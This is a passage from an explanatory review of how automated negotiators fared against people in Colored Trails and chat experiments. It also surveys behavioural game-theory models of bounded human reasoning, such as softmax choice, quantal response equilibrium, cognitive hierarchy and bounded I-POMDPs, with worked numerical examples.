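In the next two negotiations, neither side knows the other's preferences. One is between an employer and a job candidate settling terms after an interview, and the other is between England and Zimbabwe over a tobacco-control treaty. The researchers computed an equilibrium for these games but never had it play against people. They compared its offers with the results of negotiations between two people, and found that the offers gave the other side much less than human negotiators usually got. They concluded that people would reject the offers. This is plausible, especially after the fishing dispute, but they did not test it.

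Their replacement, QOAgent, looks for offers that are good for itself and reasonable for the other side, without maximising expected utility. It outscored people significantly in only one role in each scenario, as England and as the job candidate. Its successor, KBAgent, adds estimates of which proposals people will accept and make, based on a fairly small set of records of other people's negotiations. It outscored people in both roles.

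*A study of computational and human strategies in revelation games* (Peled, Gal and Kraus, 2014) notes that KBAgent assumed people would accept a computer's offers if these resembled the offers people make to each other. That assumption may not always hold. Gal and Grosz cite a study in which people trusted computer negotiators as much as human ones but treated them less fairly.

KBAgent did poorly when the researchers let people type freely in a chat window, even with a module that translated their messages into its formal language. People settled one issue at a time, while KBAgent proposed complete packages. Another agent, NegoChat, also opens with a complete package but negotiates issue by issue if the person refuses. It orders the issues using both people's typical sense of which are most urgent and aspiration adaptation theory, a theory of bounded rationality. NegoChat reached significantly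 better agreements for itself than KBAgent did, and in less time. This was partly at people's expense, since they did better on average against KBAgent.

Neither chat experiment included an equilibrium agent. KBAgent and NegoChat are evidence that data and psychology help a negotiating program, but they do not show how an equilibrium strategy would have done in the same talks.

### Revelation games

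Peled and colleagues had an equilibrium agent play against people, and published the details. They used Colored Trails, a board game designed for studying how people and programs negotiate. A player moves towards a goal square by using up a chip of the right colour for each step. Reaching the goal earns 100 points, each leftover chip is worth 5, and a player who falls short loses 10 points for every square still to go.

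In a revelation game, each of two players needs one or two chips that the other holds. Each sees two equally likely locations for the other's goal. Both decide whether to reveal their true goal, and then one proposes a trade. The other player either accepts or makes a counter-offer, which is the last offer of the game.

The player who makes the last offer has great power over an ideal opponent, who would accept any gain. On one board, both players finish with 80 points if they make no deal. In equilibrium, the player with the last offer would demand 21 chips in exchange for two and finish with 295 points, leaving the other with 105. The first proposer foresees this, so they offer the same deal immediately and accept the 105 points.

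The study recruited 403 people, and the equilibrium agent played 118 games. As first proposer, it offered people an average of 219 points more than they would get with no deal and kept 20 for itself. People accepted 82 percent of these offers. As last proposer, it offered people 25 points and demanded 215, and people rejected 54 percent of the offers. Kraus reports that people outscored the agent overall.

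The agent's generous first-round offers hurt it more than its large demands. A demand for 215 points that succeeds 46 percent of the time earns about 99 on average. The first-round offers earned about 0.82 × 20 = 16, not counting any gains from counter-offers after a refusal. The agent offered so much because its strategy assumed that people would take nearly everything in the next round. But most people would not have done this. When people played each other, their second-round offers gave the other player an average gain of 81 points.

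The researchers' alternative, SIGAL, learns what people do. It predicts that a person will accept an offer with probability

$$\Pr(\text{accept})=\frac{1}{1+e^{-u}}$$

where $u$ is a weighted sum of features of the offer and of the game so far. The person's own gain had the largest weight, 0.956. The amount by which the proposer would gain more than the person had a weight of −0.792, so people disliked unequal offers as well as small ones. The researchers estimated the weights from 44 games between people and 170 games in which people faced a program that made random offers. SIGAL then chooses the offer with the best combination of gain and chance of acceptance, with some aversion to risk.

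SIGAL outscored both people and the equilibrium agent over 238 games. People accepted 62 percent of SIGAL's first-round offers and 83 percent of its second-round offers, compared with 49 and 63 percent of offers from other people. *A Study of Computational and Human Strategies in Revelation Games* (Peled, Gal and Kraus, 2011), an earlier report on the first 228 participants, gives average gains of 111 points for SIGAL and 87 for people as first-round proposers, and 121 and 77 as second-round proposers. Only 2 percent of SIGAL's games ended without a deal, compared with 27 percent of games between people. People also gained more when they played SIGAL, averaging 112 points compared with 91 when they played each other.

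SIGAL still maximises expected utility. Its designers replaced only the normative model's assumption that the other player is an ideal reasoner. The result is therefore a strong argument against assuming ideal opponents, but does little to undermine rational-agent frameworks in general.

Participants received the same course credit whatever they scored, which is one reason for caution. A person who turned down a gain of 25 points gave up nothing outside the game, and might have accepted it despite the insult if the points had been money.

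Kraus and her collaborators also studied a version of Colored Trails in which players can break their agreements. In equilibrium, nobody hands over the promised chips. An agent that played this way in preliminary experiments usually failed to reach its goal. Its replacement, PAL, learned to predict how people respond to offers and how far they keep their promises. PAL outscored people in Lebanon, Israel and the United States.

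### A market where the equilibrium customer won

*Human–computer negotiation in a three player market setting* (Haim, Gal and colleagues, 2017) found that an equilibrium agent did very well. Its contract game has one customer and two competing service providers, each with a goal square nine steps from the customer. The customer starts with 24 chips, enough to reach either square, and each provider starts with 40. The customer can trade chips with the providers and then moves. At the end, each chip is worth 5 points. If the customer reaches a provider's square, the customer and that provider get 150 points each.

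Each provider wants a commitment from the customer. If the customer gives one provider 11 chips of the colour needed to reach the rival's square, the customer can never reach that square. In equilibrium, competition drives each provider to offer all 40 of its chips for those 11. The winner finishes with 11 chips and the bonus, worth 205 points, hardly more than the 200 it started with. The customer finishes with 370.

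The study had 500 participants in three countries. The agent played the customer in games with two human providers, and the study compared its average score with the scores of human customers in games between three people.

| Country | Equilibrium customer | Human customers | Human customers who reached a goal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Israel | 403 | 294 | 315 |
| United States | 383 | 279 | 288 |
| China | 365 | 231 | 294 |

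Some of the gap comes from simple mistakes. In the games between people, 7 percent of American customers, 17 percent of Israeli ones and 40 percent of Chinese ones never reached a goal, although they started with all the chips they needed. Some traded away the wrong chips, and others got so involved in negotiating that they stood still until the game ended. The agent always reached a goal. But the last column shows that it also outscored the people who did, because it drove a harder bargain. In 69 percent of its games, a human provider accepted a commitment, typically one that left the provider only about 5 points of the 150-point bonus. People did not give in quickly. These games lasted an average of 10 rounds, about twice as long as games between people. (The samples were small, with about 15 games for the agent in each country.)

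People rejected similarly unfair offers in the revelation games. Haim and colleagues think competition explains the difference, since a provider who refuses may lose the customer to the rival. They cite an experiment by Alvin Roth and colleagues in Israel, Japan, the United States and Yugoslavia. Prices in a competitive market moved to an extreme equilibrium in all four countries, but offers in the ultimatum game did not. Kraus adds that the customer agent could repeat its demands, whereas the agent in the revelation games had one chance. As in the revelation games, participants received a fixed payment, though Haim and colleagues cite earlier work in which paying by score had little effect on how people played Colored Trails.

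The same equilibrium worked poorly for the provider because it assumes that a customer who has committed will continue to the goal. If the customer does so with probability $p$, a provider that has traded 40 chips for 11 expects $55+150p$ points. This exceeds its initial 200 only if $p$ is above about 0.97, and customers in all three countries were less reliable than that.

Haim and colleagues therefore built a second provider, SP-RAP, which is risk-averse and uses the rate at which customers in the relevant country reached a goal in games between people. Both changes lead it to offer fewer chips. The table shows how many chips it offered in exchange for the customer's 11, and what each provider could expect if customers reached the goal at the measured rates.

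| Country | Customers reaching a goal | Expected score, equilibrium offer of 40 chips | SP-RAP's offer | Expected score, SP-RAP's offer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| China | 60% | 145 | 19 chips | 250 |
| Israel | 83% | 179.5 | 26 chips | 249.5 |
| United States | 93% | 194.5 | 33 chips | 229.5 |

SP-RAP's actual averages were close to these. It averaged 255 points in China, where people in the same role averaged 220, and 240 in Israel, where people averaged 200. In the United States it did not score significantly higher than the original provider. Customers accepted its offers about as often as the original provider's, so the extra chips were wasted.

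The reports disagree about how badly the original provider agent did. *Human-Computer Negotiation in Three-Player Market Settings*, an earlier paper by Haim, Gal and colleagues on 398 of the participants in these games, reports that people significantly outscored the agent in China and the United States but not in Israel. The results section of the 2017 article reports no significant difference in any country, though its discussion still says that people did better. Either way, the equilibrium strategy gave the provider none of the advantage it gave the customer.

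Even SP-RAP offered people more than it needed to. The researchers used the few available records of human offers to find a smaller offer that people would still accept. In 16 games in Israel, people accepted commitments just as often from a provider that offered 21 chips instead of 26, and the provider averaged 265 points instead of 240.

### When does equilibrium play work?

Kraus also had agents play persuasion games, in which a sender gives a person truthful but possibly incomplete information to influence a choice. The equilibrium agent assumed that the person would maximise expected value. The other agent, LUQA, used a model fitted to people's behaviour, in which they weigh several attributes and are more likely, but not certain, to choose better options. LUQA scored significantly higher when people were choosing a road, but not in the "Sandwich game", where they were trying to make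 a profit.

Kraus suggests that people find it easier to maximise money than a score that depends on travel time. If so, the equilibrium agent did well in the Sandwich game because its assumption about people happened to be roughly true.

Kraus's more general explanation is that equilibrium agents do better when the person has few decisions to make. The receiver in a persuasion game chooses one action, as does the attacker in a security game, where she also considers equilibrium strategies useful. A negotiator makes many decisions and could depart from the equilibrium at each one.

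This does not fit the other results well. A player in a revelation game decides whether to reveal a goal, makes at most one offer and answers at most one, yet the equilibrium agent did badly. The contract game lasted 10 rounds with the equilibrium customer, which did very well. Choosing a road is a single decision, but the fitted model still helped.

The results fit better with the explanation that equilibrium agents do badly when their payoff depends on a person's later moves and they predict those moves wrongly. Once it had a deal, the equilibrium customer could walk to the goal by itself, whereas the equilibrium provider had already handed over its chips and needed the customer to finish. In the revelation games, the agent based its first offer on a harsh counter-offer that people rarely made. Competition also matters, since it makes people less willing to refuse a bad deal. But this explanation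 comes after the fact, from a few games designed by overlapping groups of researchers. Haim and colleagues say it remains hard to predict which strategies will succeed in a complex setting.

### The cost of learning from people

Kraus acknowledges that learned agents are difficult to move to new settings. NegoChat used data from Israel and Egypt, and preparing it for experiments elsewhere took a lot of time and effort. SIGAL could handle rule changes in a revelation game without new data, but a completely different game would require new data and a new model. Groups of people also differ within the same game. In the revelation games, online workers accepted 75 percent of first-round proposals, while students accepted 59 percent.

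An equilibrium agent needs only the rules and payoffs of the game. This helped in the contract game, where Haim and colleagues had fewer than 50 offers from human providers in Israel, too few to train a model in the usual way. SP-RAP kept the equilibrium calculation and needed just one rate describing people in each country. But even that rate could not be reused from one country to another. With the American rate, SP-RAP would have offered 33 chips in China, and its expected score would have been only 90 + 150 × 0.6 = 180 points, less than it had at the start.

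These agents also predate negotiators built on large language models, which can read and write free text without a separate translation module. That should remove part of the work of adapting an agent like NegoChat, but the agent would still need information about which offers people in a new culture accept.

Azaria, in *Irrational, but Adaptive and Goal Oriented*, agrees that agents relying on pure game theory often do poorly with people, but also criticises the usual replacement, which is to fit a fixed model to people's past actions and choose the agent's best response to it. Such a model leaves out people's goals, so it needs more data and generalises badly when those goals change. It also does not account for people adapting to the agent. For example, if a self-driving car stops on a highway whenever it predicts that someone wants to cross, more people may start crossing there.

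One of Azaria's proposed remedies is for the agent to maximise a mixture of its own utility $u(A)$ and the person's utility $u(H)$:

$$\beta\,u(A)+(1-\beta)\,u(H)$$

People who depart from the model's predictions will probably do so in ways that benefit themselves, so an agent that already gives some weight to their interests should lose less when they do. The less accurate the model, the smaller $\beta$ should be. However, the agent must then estimate what the person wants, and Azaria notes that people may not fully know this themselves, or may hide it to get a better deal.

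## Adding human error and limited depth to the rational model

SIGAL, the program that did well in the revelation games, maximised its own expected utility but used a fitted formula to predict how people answer offers. Many behavioural economists model people, too, as agents who pursue payoffs and form beliefs about others, then add a few human limits that experiments can measure. Two especially common ones are that people make mistakes, more often when a mistake lowers their payoff only slightly, and that they follow "I think that you think" reasoning for only a few steps.

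The main advantage of such a model is that it still takes the game's payoffs as input. Unlike SIGAL's weights, a parameter for how carefully people choose could in principle be estimated from one set of games and used to predict behaviour in another. The model also keeps the ideal reasoner as a special case, so fitting it to data measures how far people fall short of that ideal. A designer can then use the fitted model inside a larger system. For example, *A Fair Objective for Human-Empowerment-Preserving AI* (Heitzig and Potham, 2026) proposes an objective for AI that takes a model of boundedly rational people as given. These advantages are much smaller if the parameters change with every game.

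### Softmax choice

Psychologists who asked people which of two lights was brighter found that they seldom erred when the difference was large, but came close to guessing when it was small. Goeree, Holt and Palfrey (2018), in *Stochastic Game Theory for Social Science*, trace the economists' model of error back to such experiments, with expected payoff in place of brightness. If $u(a)$ is the expected utility of action $a$, a person chooses it with probability

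$$\Pr(a)=\frac{e^{\lambda u(a)}}{\sum_{a'}e^{\lambda u(a')}}$$

This rule is called softmax choice, logit choice or quantal response. The parameter $\lambda$ is the person's precision. At $\lambda=0$ the person chooses at random, and as $\lambda$ grows the choice approaches the best response. With $\lambda=1$, a person picks the better of two options 73 percent of the time when it is worth 1 point more, and 95 percent of the time when it is worth 3 points more.

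One way to derive the rule is to assume that people perceive each option's value with a random error and choose whichever looks best. If the errors are independent draws from a bell-like curve called the extreme-value distribution, the formula above follows exactly. The errors can represent slips of attention or things the person cares about that the model leaves out.

Precision depends on the unit of payment: a $\lambda$ of 0.1 per cent is the same as a $\lambda$ of 10 per dollar. Anyone who wants to carry an estimate from one game to another therefore has to put the payoffs on a common scale first. (Researchers also use softmax choice to infer people's goals from their actions and to plan security patrols.)

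### Quantal response equilibrium

The softmax rule covers one person's choice, but in a game the value of each action also depends on what the other players do, and they make mistakes too. In 1995 Richard McKelvey and Thomas Palfrey defined a quantal response equilibrium as a set of strategies in which every player makes a softmax choice based on accurate beliefs about the others' error-prone behaviour. Players err only in acting on those beliefs.

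Goeree, Holt and Palfrey (2005) use a lopsided version of the coin game as an example in *Regular Quantal Response Equilibrium*. The first number in each cell is Row's payoff and the second is Column's.

| | Column plays Left | Column plays Right |
|---|---|---|
| Row plays Up | 9, −1 | −1, 1 |
| Row plays Down | −1, 1 | 1, −1 |

If the 9 were a 1, both players would choose each action half the time in the Nash equilibrium. Raising it to 9 doesn't change Row's equilibrium strategy, because Row still has to keep Column indifferent between Left and Right, and Column's payoffs are the same as before. Only Column's strategy changes, to playing Left one time in six. But real players in Row's position choose Up more often when it pays more.

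Quantal response equilibrium predicts this. With $\lambda=1$ for both players, Row plays Up about 76 percent of the time and Column plays Left about 26 percent. Each probability is the softmax response to the other. When Column plays Left 26 percent of the time, Up is worth about 1.15 points more to Row than Down, so Row picks Up 76 percent of the time. Against that Row, Left is worth about 1.03 points less to Column than Right, so Column picks Left 26 percent of the time.

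### Level-k and the cognitive hierarchy

Unlike quantal response equilibrium, level-k models limit how deeply people reason. In the "beauty contest" game, for example, each member of a large group names a number from 0 to 100, and whoever is closest to two-thirds of the average wins. Level-0 players pick at random without thinking about the others, which gives an average of 50. A level-1 player expects this and names 33. A level-2 player expects everyone to name 33 and names 22. Repeating this reasoning indefinitely leads to 0, the Nash equilibrium. But a player who names 0 when the average is 35 will lose to almost anyone who stopped at the first or second step.

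A level-2 player in this model believes that everyone else is at level 1, which is an odd thing to believe about a crowd. In 2004 Colin Camerer, Teck-Hua Ho and Juin Kuan Chong proposed the cognitive hierarchy, in which players respond to a mixture of all the levels below their own. The share of the population at level $k$ follows a Poisson distribution,

$$f(k)=\frac{e^{-\tau}\tau^{k}}{k!}$$

where $\tau$ is the average number of steps people take. Camerer and his co-authors suggested 1.5 as a reasonable guess. A level-2 player then believes that 40 percent of the others are at level 0 and 60 percent at level 1, expects an average of 0.4 × 50 + 0.6 × 33.3 = 40, and names 27.

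The level-0 agent in an I-POMDP already chooses the best action, so economists would call it level 1. The economists' models also describe a single choice without feedback, so their players cannot learn about each other.

Every higher level depends on what the model assumes about level 0. Random play is a natural assumption when people are naming a number, but a poor one when they are walking across a room. *On the Utility of Accounting for Human Beliefs about AI Intention* (Yu, Kasumba et al., 2024) replaces random play with an imitation model trained on about 136,000 decisions in a game where two players on a grid must reach matching goals. The level-1 person in this model watches the partner's moves and uses Bayes' rule to infer the partner's goal, assuming the partner moves as a typical human would. An agent that planned around these inferences did better with people than one that assumed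 they were oblivious to its moves.

### Testing the models on unseen games

A model with adjustable parameters usually fits the data used to adjust it better than it predicts new data. Wright and Leyton-Brown (2013), in *Predicting Human Behavior in Unrepeated, Simultaneous-Move Games*, therefore fitted each model on some games and scored it by the probability it assigned to the choices people made in other games. They pooled ten published datasets, with 13,863 choices in 142 two-player games played without repetition.

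Wright and Leyton-Brown could not include unmodified Nash equilibrium in their comparison, because in 82 percent of the games every equilibrium gave zero probability to an action that at least one person took. They added the assumption that players sometimes choose at random, and found that in the best-fitting version players did so well over half the time.

The main behavioural models combine error and depth in different ways:

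| Model | Errors | Depth | Fitted parameters |
|---|---|---|---|
| Quantal response equilibrium | Softmax | Unlimited | Precision λ |
| Level-k | Fixed chance of error at each level | Each level responds to the one below | Shares of levels 1 and 2, two error rates |
| Cognitive hierarchy | None above level 0 | Each level responds to all those below | Average depth τ |
| Quantal level-k | Softmax | Each level responds to the one below | Shares of levels 1 and 2, three precisions |
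| Quantal cognitive hierarchy | Softmax | Each level responds to all those below | λ and τ |

Models with only softmax errors predicted better on some datasets and models with only limited depth on others, so error and limited depth evidently capture different aspects of people's choices. Quantal level-k, which Dale Stahl and Paul Wilson proposed in 1994, includes both, and it predicted best overall among the established models. On the pooled data, the cognitive hierarchy made people's choices about 10⁹⁰ times as probable as random guessing did, and quantal level-k made them about 5 × 10¹⁰⁸ times as probable. The ratios are so large because small advantages multiply over many choices.

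The fitted parameters of quantal level-k were strange, however. Level-2 players seemed to believe that level-1 players were much less precise than they were, with a $\lambda$ of 0.05 per cent instead of 0.16. Wright and Leyton-Brown suspected that level-2 players instead expected a mixture of level-1 and random players, whose combined behaviour looks like that of very careless level-1 players. They therefore built the quantal cognitive hierarchy in the last row of the table. With two parameters instead of five, it predicted better than quantal level-k, at about 3 × 10¹¹⁰ times random guessing.

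Their estimates of depth were low. For the plain cognitive hierarchy, $\tau$ was between 0.70 and 0.76, about half of Camerer's figure. (The paper's introduction gives an even lower range, 0.51 to 0.59.) At 0.73, nearly half the population would be at level 0, compared with 22 percent at 1.5. Part of that high share is an artefact, because the plain cognitive hierarchy can explain mistakes only as level-0 play. But quantal level-k allows for mistakes separately and still placed 32 percent of people at level 0, so a good deal of play may not be strategic.

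Estimates of $\tau$ also varied around the average. The median was 1.43 in the smallest dataset and 0.22 in the four games with more than five actions per player. Two parameters can predict play in a large, mixed collection of games fairly well without being fixed features of human nature. The collection includes only two-player games in which each player makes a single decision, mostly from three actions.

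### Can quantal response equilibrium explain anything at all?

Papers on quantal response equilibrium often reported a close fit to a single experiment as strong support for the theory. Haile, Hortacsu and Kosenok (2008), in *On the Empirical Content of Quantal Response Equilibrium*, proved that such a fit can be uninformative, because the general theory allows many distributions of errors in perceived payoffs. Suppose the errors average zero and are independent across actions, but their distributions may differ between actions. Then for any game, and any pattern of play that gives every action some probability, some choice of error distributions makes that pattern a quantal response equilibrium. The same is true if all actions share one distribution but the errors may be correlated.

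Goeree and colleagues show how easily a theorist can match any choice frequency by adjusting the error distribution. In their example, a person chooses between two options, worth 1 and 2, and always sees the better one correctly. The error on the worse option is +2 with 90 percent probability and −18 with 10 percent probability, so it averages zero. The person therefore sees the worse option as worth 3, and picks it, 90 percent of the time. The theorist can match any other frequency by changing the 90 percent.

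Applied researchers almost always restrict the errors by assuming that they are independent and identically distributed, usually with the distribution that gives softmax choice. This rules out some behaviour, but how much depends on the game. Haile and colleagues discuss an example with three actions per player in which softmax errors make one action very rare but allow almost any split between the other two, as long as the better one is chosen at least as often, so a good fit in that game is little evidence for the model. They also note that researchers typically estimated a new $\lambda$ for each version of an experiment, so a change in behaviour between versions could not count against the theory.

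Replying to an earlier draft, Goeree and colleagues accept the proof and restrict the theory. In a "regular" quantal response equilibrium, every action has some chance of being played, probabilities change smoothly with payoffs, an action becomes more likely when its own expected payoff rises, and actions with higher expected payoffs are more likely than those with lower ones. The last condition excludes the rigged example. In the lopsided coin game, the four conditions together require Row to play Up at least half the time and Column to play Left between a sixth and a half of the time, which leaves only a sixth of all possible outcomes. They also imply that Row plays Up more often as the payoff to Up rises, whatever the exact form of the errors.

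In their 2018 primer, Goeree and colleagues go further and call the objection "irrelevant" because independent and identically distributed errors are standard. This dismissal is too quick, since Haile and his co-authors had already questioned that assumption, arguing that errors may well be larger when the stakes are larger and that similar actions may have similar errors. The 2005 reply itself makes the first point, observing that a 25-cent mistake is unlikely in a decision about pennies and common in one about hundreds of dollars.

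Both sides agree that the theory's testable predictions come from restrictions on the errors. To be useful for prediction, one set of restrictions, fixed in advance, has to work in games that weren't used to choose it. Haile and colleagues therefore recommend comparisons across games. Wright and Leyton-Brown's test comes close to what they recommend, since it converts payoffs to cents and uses a single set of parameters for all the unseen games. Softmax errors were useful in that test, but quantal response equilibrium alone was not the best way to use them.

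### An I-POMDP that learns slowly and chooses imperfectly

People who play the same opponent repeatedly may also learn less than the evidence warrants. Qu, Doshi and Goodie (2012), in *Modeling Deep Strategic Reasoning by Humans in Competitive Games*, added this third limit to an I-POMDP. Their data came from an experiment in which people played a series of fixed-sum games, with the two sides taking turns to move or stay. Participants believed that the opponent was human, but it was a program of one of three types: a myopic opponent that ignored what the participant would do next, a predictive one that anticipated a myopic participant, or a super-predictive one that anticipated a predictive participant.

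The modelled participant starts with a probability for each type of opponent. After each observation $o$, it revises the probability of every type $\theta$ by

$$b'(\theta)\;\propto\; b(\theta)\,\Pr(o\mid\theta)^{\gamma}$$

With $\gamma=1$ the update is Bayes' rule, and with $\gamma=0$ the participant ignores the evidence. Suppose types A and B start out equally likely, and the opponent makes a move that is nine times as probable under A as under B. Bayes' rule raises the probability of A from 0.50 to 0.90. With $\gamma=0.164$, the likelihood ratio of 9 is reduced to $9^{0.164}\approx1.43$, and the probability rises only to about 0.59. The participant would need about six such observations to reach 0.90.

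Next, the model uses the revised belief to calculate the expected utility of moving and of staying, as any I-POMDP does. It then chooses between them using a softmax with precision $\lambda_1$. With $\lambda_1=3.259$ and a utility gap of 0.2, the participant takes the better action with probability $1/(1+e^{-0.652})$, or about 66 percent. A gap of 1 would raise this to 96 percent.

The participant also allows for mistakes by the opponent, with a separate precision $\lambda_2$. Qu and colleagues estimated it from "catch" games in which any rational opponent would move, so a participant who expected the opponent to stay must have expected an error. At the estimated value of 1.959, the opponent would choose the better action only about 60 percent of the time at a gap of 0.2. Participants apparently thought the other player was more careless than they were.

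The other two parameters came from the remaining games, separately for each group of participants. The last column gives the belief that the fitted $\gamma$ would produce in the nine-to-one example.

| Opponent | γ | λ₁ | Belief after one observation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Myopic | 0.164 | 3.259 | 0.59 |
| Predictive | 0.049 | 3.906 | 0.53 |
| Super-predictive | 0.221 | 3.768 | 0.62 |

Precision was similar in all three groups, but the weight people gave to evidence varied more than fourfold. A designer could perhaps reuse the precision value with a new opponent, but hardly the evidence weight.

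Qu and colleagues compared the model with three others on data not used for fitting: the same I-POMDP without errors by the opponent, a model that plays at random, and weighted fictitious play. Weighted fictitious play does not model the opponent's reasoning and predicts from the frequency of past moves, giving recent moves more weight. The table shows the mean squared error for two of the groups, first for participants' own moves and then for their expectations of the opponent.

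| Model | Moves, myopic opponent | Moves, super-predictive opponent | Expectations, myopic opponent | Expectations, super-predictive opponent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| I-POMDP, both sides err | 0.0014 | 0.0009 | 0.0020 | 0.0010 |
| I-POMDP, only the participant errs | 0.0025 | 0.0008 | 0.0016 | 0.0014 |
| Weighted fictitious play | 0.0123 | 0.0082 | 0.0103 | 0.0120 |
| Random | 0.0041 | 0.4502 | 0.0035 | 0.3807 |

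The I-POMDPs' error was several hundred times smaller than that of random play against the super-predictive opponent. Random play was close to what people did against the myopic opponent, and weighted fictitious play did worse than random there. The extra parameter for the opponent's errors made a significant difference in only the first of the four columns (p = 0.015).

Fictitious play had as many parameters as the simpler I-POMDP, so greater flexibility does not explain why the I-POMDP did better. But the I-POMDP had the advantage of a list of possible opponents that consisted of exactly the three types the experimenters had programmed. An agent meeting a stranger has no such list. Doshi, Qu and colleagues (2012), in *Modeling Human Recursive Reasoning*, a companion article on these models, do not claim without more evidence that the models are cognitively plausible. People may behave as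 if they discounted evidence by a power of 0.164 without actually doing so, and some psychologists make this criticism of the whole family of models.

The companion article also reports that people's depth of reasoning depends on the game. In games where both sides could gain, most participants assumed that their opponent did not reason about them. When the experimenters made the game simpler and strictly competitive, participants typically reasoned one level deeper.

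### Trust, guilt and planning ahead

Error and limited depth do not explain why people are generous to strangers. In the ten-round trust game, an investor receives $20 each round and can send any part of it to a trustee. The experimenter triples the amount, and the trustee returns as much as they like. Two ideal players who cared only about money would never send anything, but real investors do, and real trustees send money back.

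Ray, King-Casas and colleagues (2008), in *Bayesian Model of Behaviour in Economic Games*, handled this by changing what the players want. Player $i$, who receives $x_i$ while the other receives $x_j$, has the utility

$$U_i=x_i-\alpha_i\max(x_j-x_i,0)-\beta_i\max(x_i-x_j,0)$$

where $\alpha$ measures envy and $\beta$ guilt. A trustee who is ahead and gives back a dollar loses that dollar and narrows the gap by two, which relieves guilt worth $2\beta$. Giving is therefore worthwhile in itself only if $\beta$ is above one half. The researchers gave their trustees a $\beta$ of either 0.3 or 0.7, so that one type would keep everything in the last round and the other would share. Neither player knows the other's type. Both make softmax choices, update by Bayes' rule, and assume that the other reasons one level less deeply.

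These ingredients are enough to produce reputations. In one simulated game, an investor sent $15 to a trustee with little guilt, who returned $30 of the resulting $45. The investor's probability that the trustee was the guilty type rose from 0.5 to about 0.75, and the investor sent the full $20 in the next round. The trustee then began to keep more, the investor cut back, and in rounds 5 and 7 the trustee tried to win the investor back. Between two level-0 players, trust would have collapsed after the first mean return. However, more depth was not always better. Level-1 investors earned the most with cooperative trustees, while level-2 investors typically offered less.

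The researchers then ran the model in reverse to classify 102 pairs of students by depth and guilt. It classified 48 percent of trustees as cooperative when the players were anonymous and 30 percent when they had met. Investors got back 120 percent of what they had sent when anonymous and 109 percent when they had met the trustee, which fits the labels. Ray and colleagues also tested whether the method could recover the traits of simulated players. It distinguished cooperative trustees from uncooperative ones well, but often misclassified selfish level-1 trustees as level-2, because both return money early on to encourage the investor.

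The model must also capture the limit on how far ahead people plan, as in the Tiger game. *Monte Carlo Planning Method Estimates Planning Horizons during Interactive Social Exchange* (Hula, Montague and Dayan, 2015) reports that the computation needed to solve I-POMDPs had limited earlier studies of the ten-round trust game to a planning horizon of two rounds. Its method samples possible futures rather than working through all of them. It repeatedly draws a possible partner from the player's current beliefs and simulates the rest of the game with that partner, trying the more promising actions more often. The average results estimate each action's value. This made it practical to estimate the planning horizon as another trait, alongside preferences and depth.

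### Human depth against machines

Nearly all of these estimates come from people who were playing other people, or believed they were. *Humans expect rationality and cooperation from LLM opponents in strategic games* (2025), a study of beauty contests against language models, points out that people have long experience of how other humans think but no settled expectations about a language model. If people adjust their depth of reasoning to their opponent, a level measured among humans may be wrong for a person playing a machine.

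Griessinger, Coricelli and Khamassi, in *Belief over Reward in Human and AI Competition*, found some evidence that how deeply people reason depends on their opponent. In their repeated game, one player's most tempting action is also the one to play most in equilibrium, while the other player's is the one to play least. Sixty-four people played against each other, and 76 played against what they knew were programs. Some programs only tracked the person's past choices, and others also allowed for their own influence on the person. A model of the second, deeper kind best described most of the human players. Among the more strategic players in the favoured role, those who faced programs reasoned more deeply than those who faced people. The two groups were students in different countries, though, so the opponent may not be the only cause.

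In the same study, people's depth in the repeated game did not match their depth in one-shot games without feedback, so a level measured in one setting may not apply in another. *LLM Agents as Static Level-k Players in Behavioural Games* (2026), which compares language models with human play, likewise treats a level fixed for the whole game as a poor description of people, who differ from one another and change as they play.

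The value of deeper reasoning also depends on the other players. *Not Yet* (2026) reports a tournament of Colonel Blotto, a game in which each side divides its troops among several battlefields and wins those where it has sent more. Results did not improve steadily with depth of reasoning. People beat the language models that took part because people's rules of thumb were better suited to the mix of opponents, although other models or prompts might have done better.

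Aref, Wei and Mandayam (2026), in *Bounded Reasoning*, tested whether forecasts from a cognitive hierarchy model help people defend a computer network. Eighty people defended a six-node network for 40 rounds against a program that was learning to attack it, and half of them also saw the forecasts, which took the attacker's behaviour into account. The forecasts produced no reliable overall gain in the amount of data protected. With 40 people in each group, the study could easily have missed a moderate benefit, and participants chose which version to join. It also did not test whether people reason at the levels the theory describes.

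Unlike the automated defenders, the participants were more likely to defend the same node again after a success than after a failure. Aref and colleagues connect this habit with prospect theory, in which people weigh gains and losses differently. A precision and a level of reasoning would not produce the habit by themselves, so a modeller would need another parameter to predict it.

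## Treating human thought as the best use of limited computation

Adding error and limited depth to a rational model helps to describe people, but it does not explain why they are more precise or reason more deeply in one game than in another. A more ambitious approach is to try to predict these limits by assuming that people think in whatever way leaves them best off once the time and effort of thinking are taken into account. A player who stops after two steps of "I think that you think" may be right to stop if a third step would be hard work and would seldom change the choice.

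If people make the best use of limited computation, a model of a person can be both optimal and realistic, because people optimise their way of thinking rather than each action. Ho and Griffiths (2021), in *Cognitive science as a source of forward and inverse models*, explain why engineers might want such a theory. Expected utility theory makes a prediction for any situation, but the prediction is often wrong. Psychologists have compiled a long list of human biases since the 1970s, but it is hard to know which will dominate in a new setting. A theory that accounts for the time and effort of thinking could apply to new settings too, since changing the task or the effort required yields a new prediction.

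### Choosing a program instead of a move

The idea has roots in artificial intelligence, where Russell and Subramanian's *Provably Bounded-Optimal Agents* (1995) proposed a standard of rationality that a real machine can meet. A perfectly rational chess computer would make the best move at every moment, which no machine can do because finding the move takes time. A program that searched for the best move while ignoring the clock might take 10⁵⁰ times too long. The program could instead work out how best to spend its thinking time on each move, but that calculation takes time too.

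Russell and Subramanian therefore optimise the whole program. For a machine $M$ and a set of environments $\mathbf{E}$, the bounded-optimal program is

$$l_{\text{opt}}=\arg\max_{l\in\mathcal{L}_M}V(l,M,\mathbf{E})$$

where $\mathcal{L}_M$ contains every program that $M$ can run, and $V$ is the expected value of what happens when $M$ runs program $l$. This value includes the consequences of acting too late. A slow program that finds brilliant chess moves can therefore score worse than a quick one that finds decent moves.

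One of their examples is a mail-sorting machine that has to read each address before the next letter arrives. It has several reading procedures, and the slower ones are more accurate. If the next letter's arrival time is known, the machine should run the most accurate procedure that will finish in time. If an answer loses a fixed amount of value $c$ with each second of delay, it should run the procedure with the highest $q-ct$, where $q$ is the expected quality of the answer and $t$ is the running time. If letters arrive unpredictably, it may do better to run a quick, rough procedure first and then a slower one, so that it always has some answer ready. In a simulation with about six letters a minute, the best sequence outperformed the best single procedure by about 7 percent on the same hardware.

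Lieder and Griffiths (2020), in *Resource-rational analysis*, apply this standard to people under the name resource rationality. For a single decision, the best procedure, or heuristic, is

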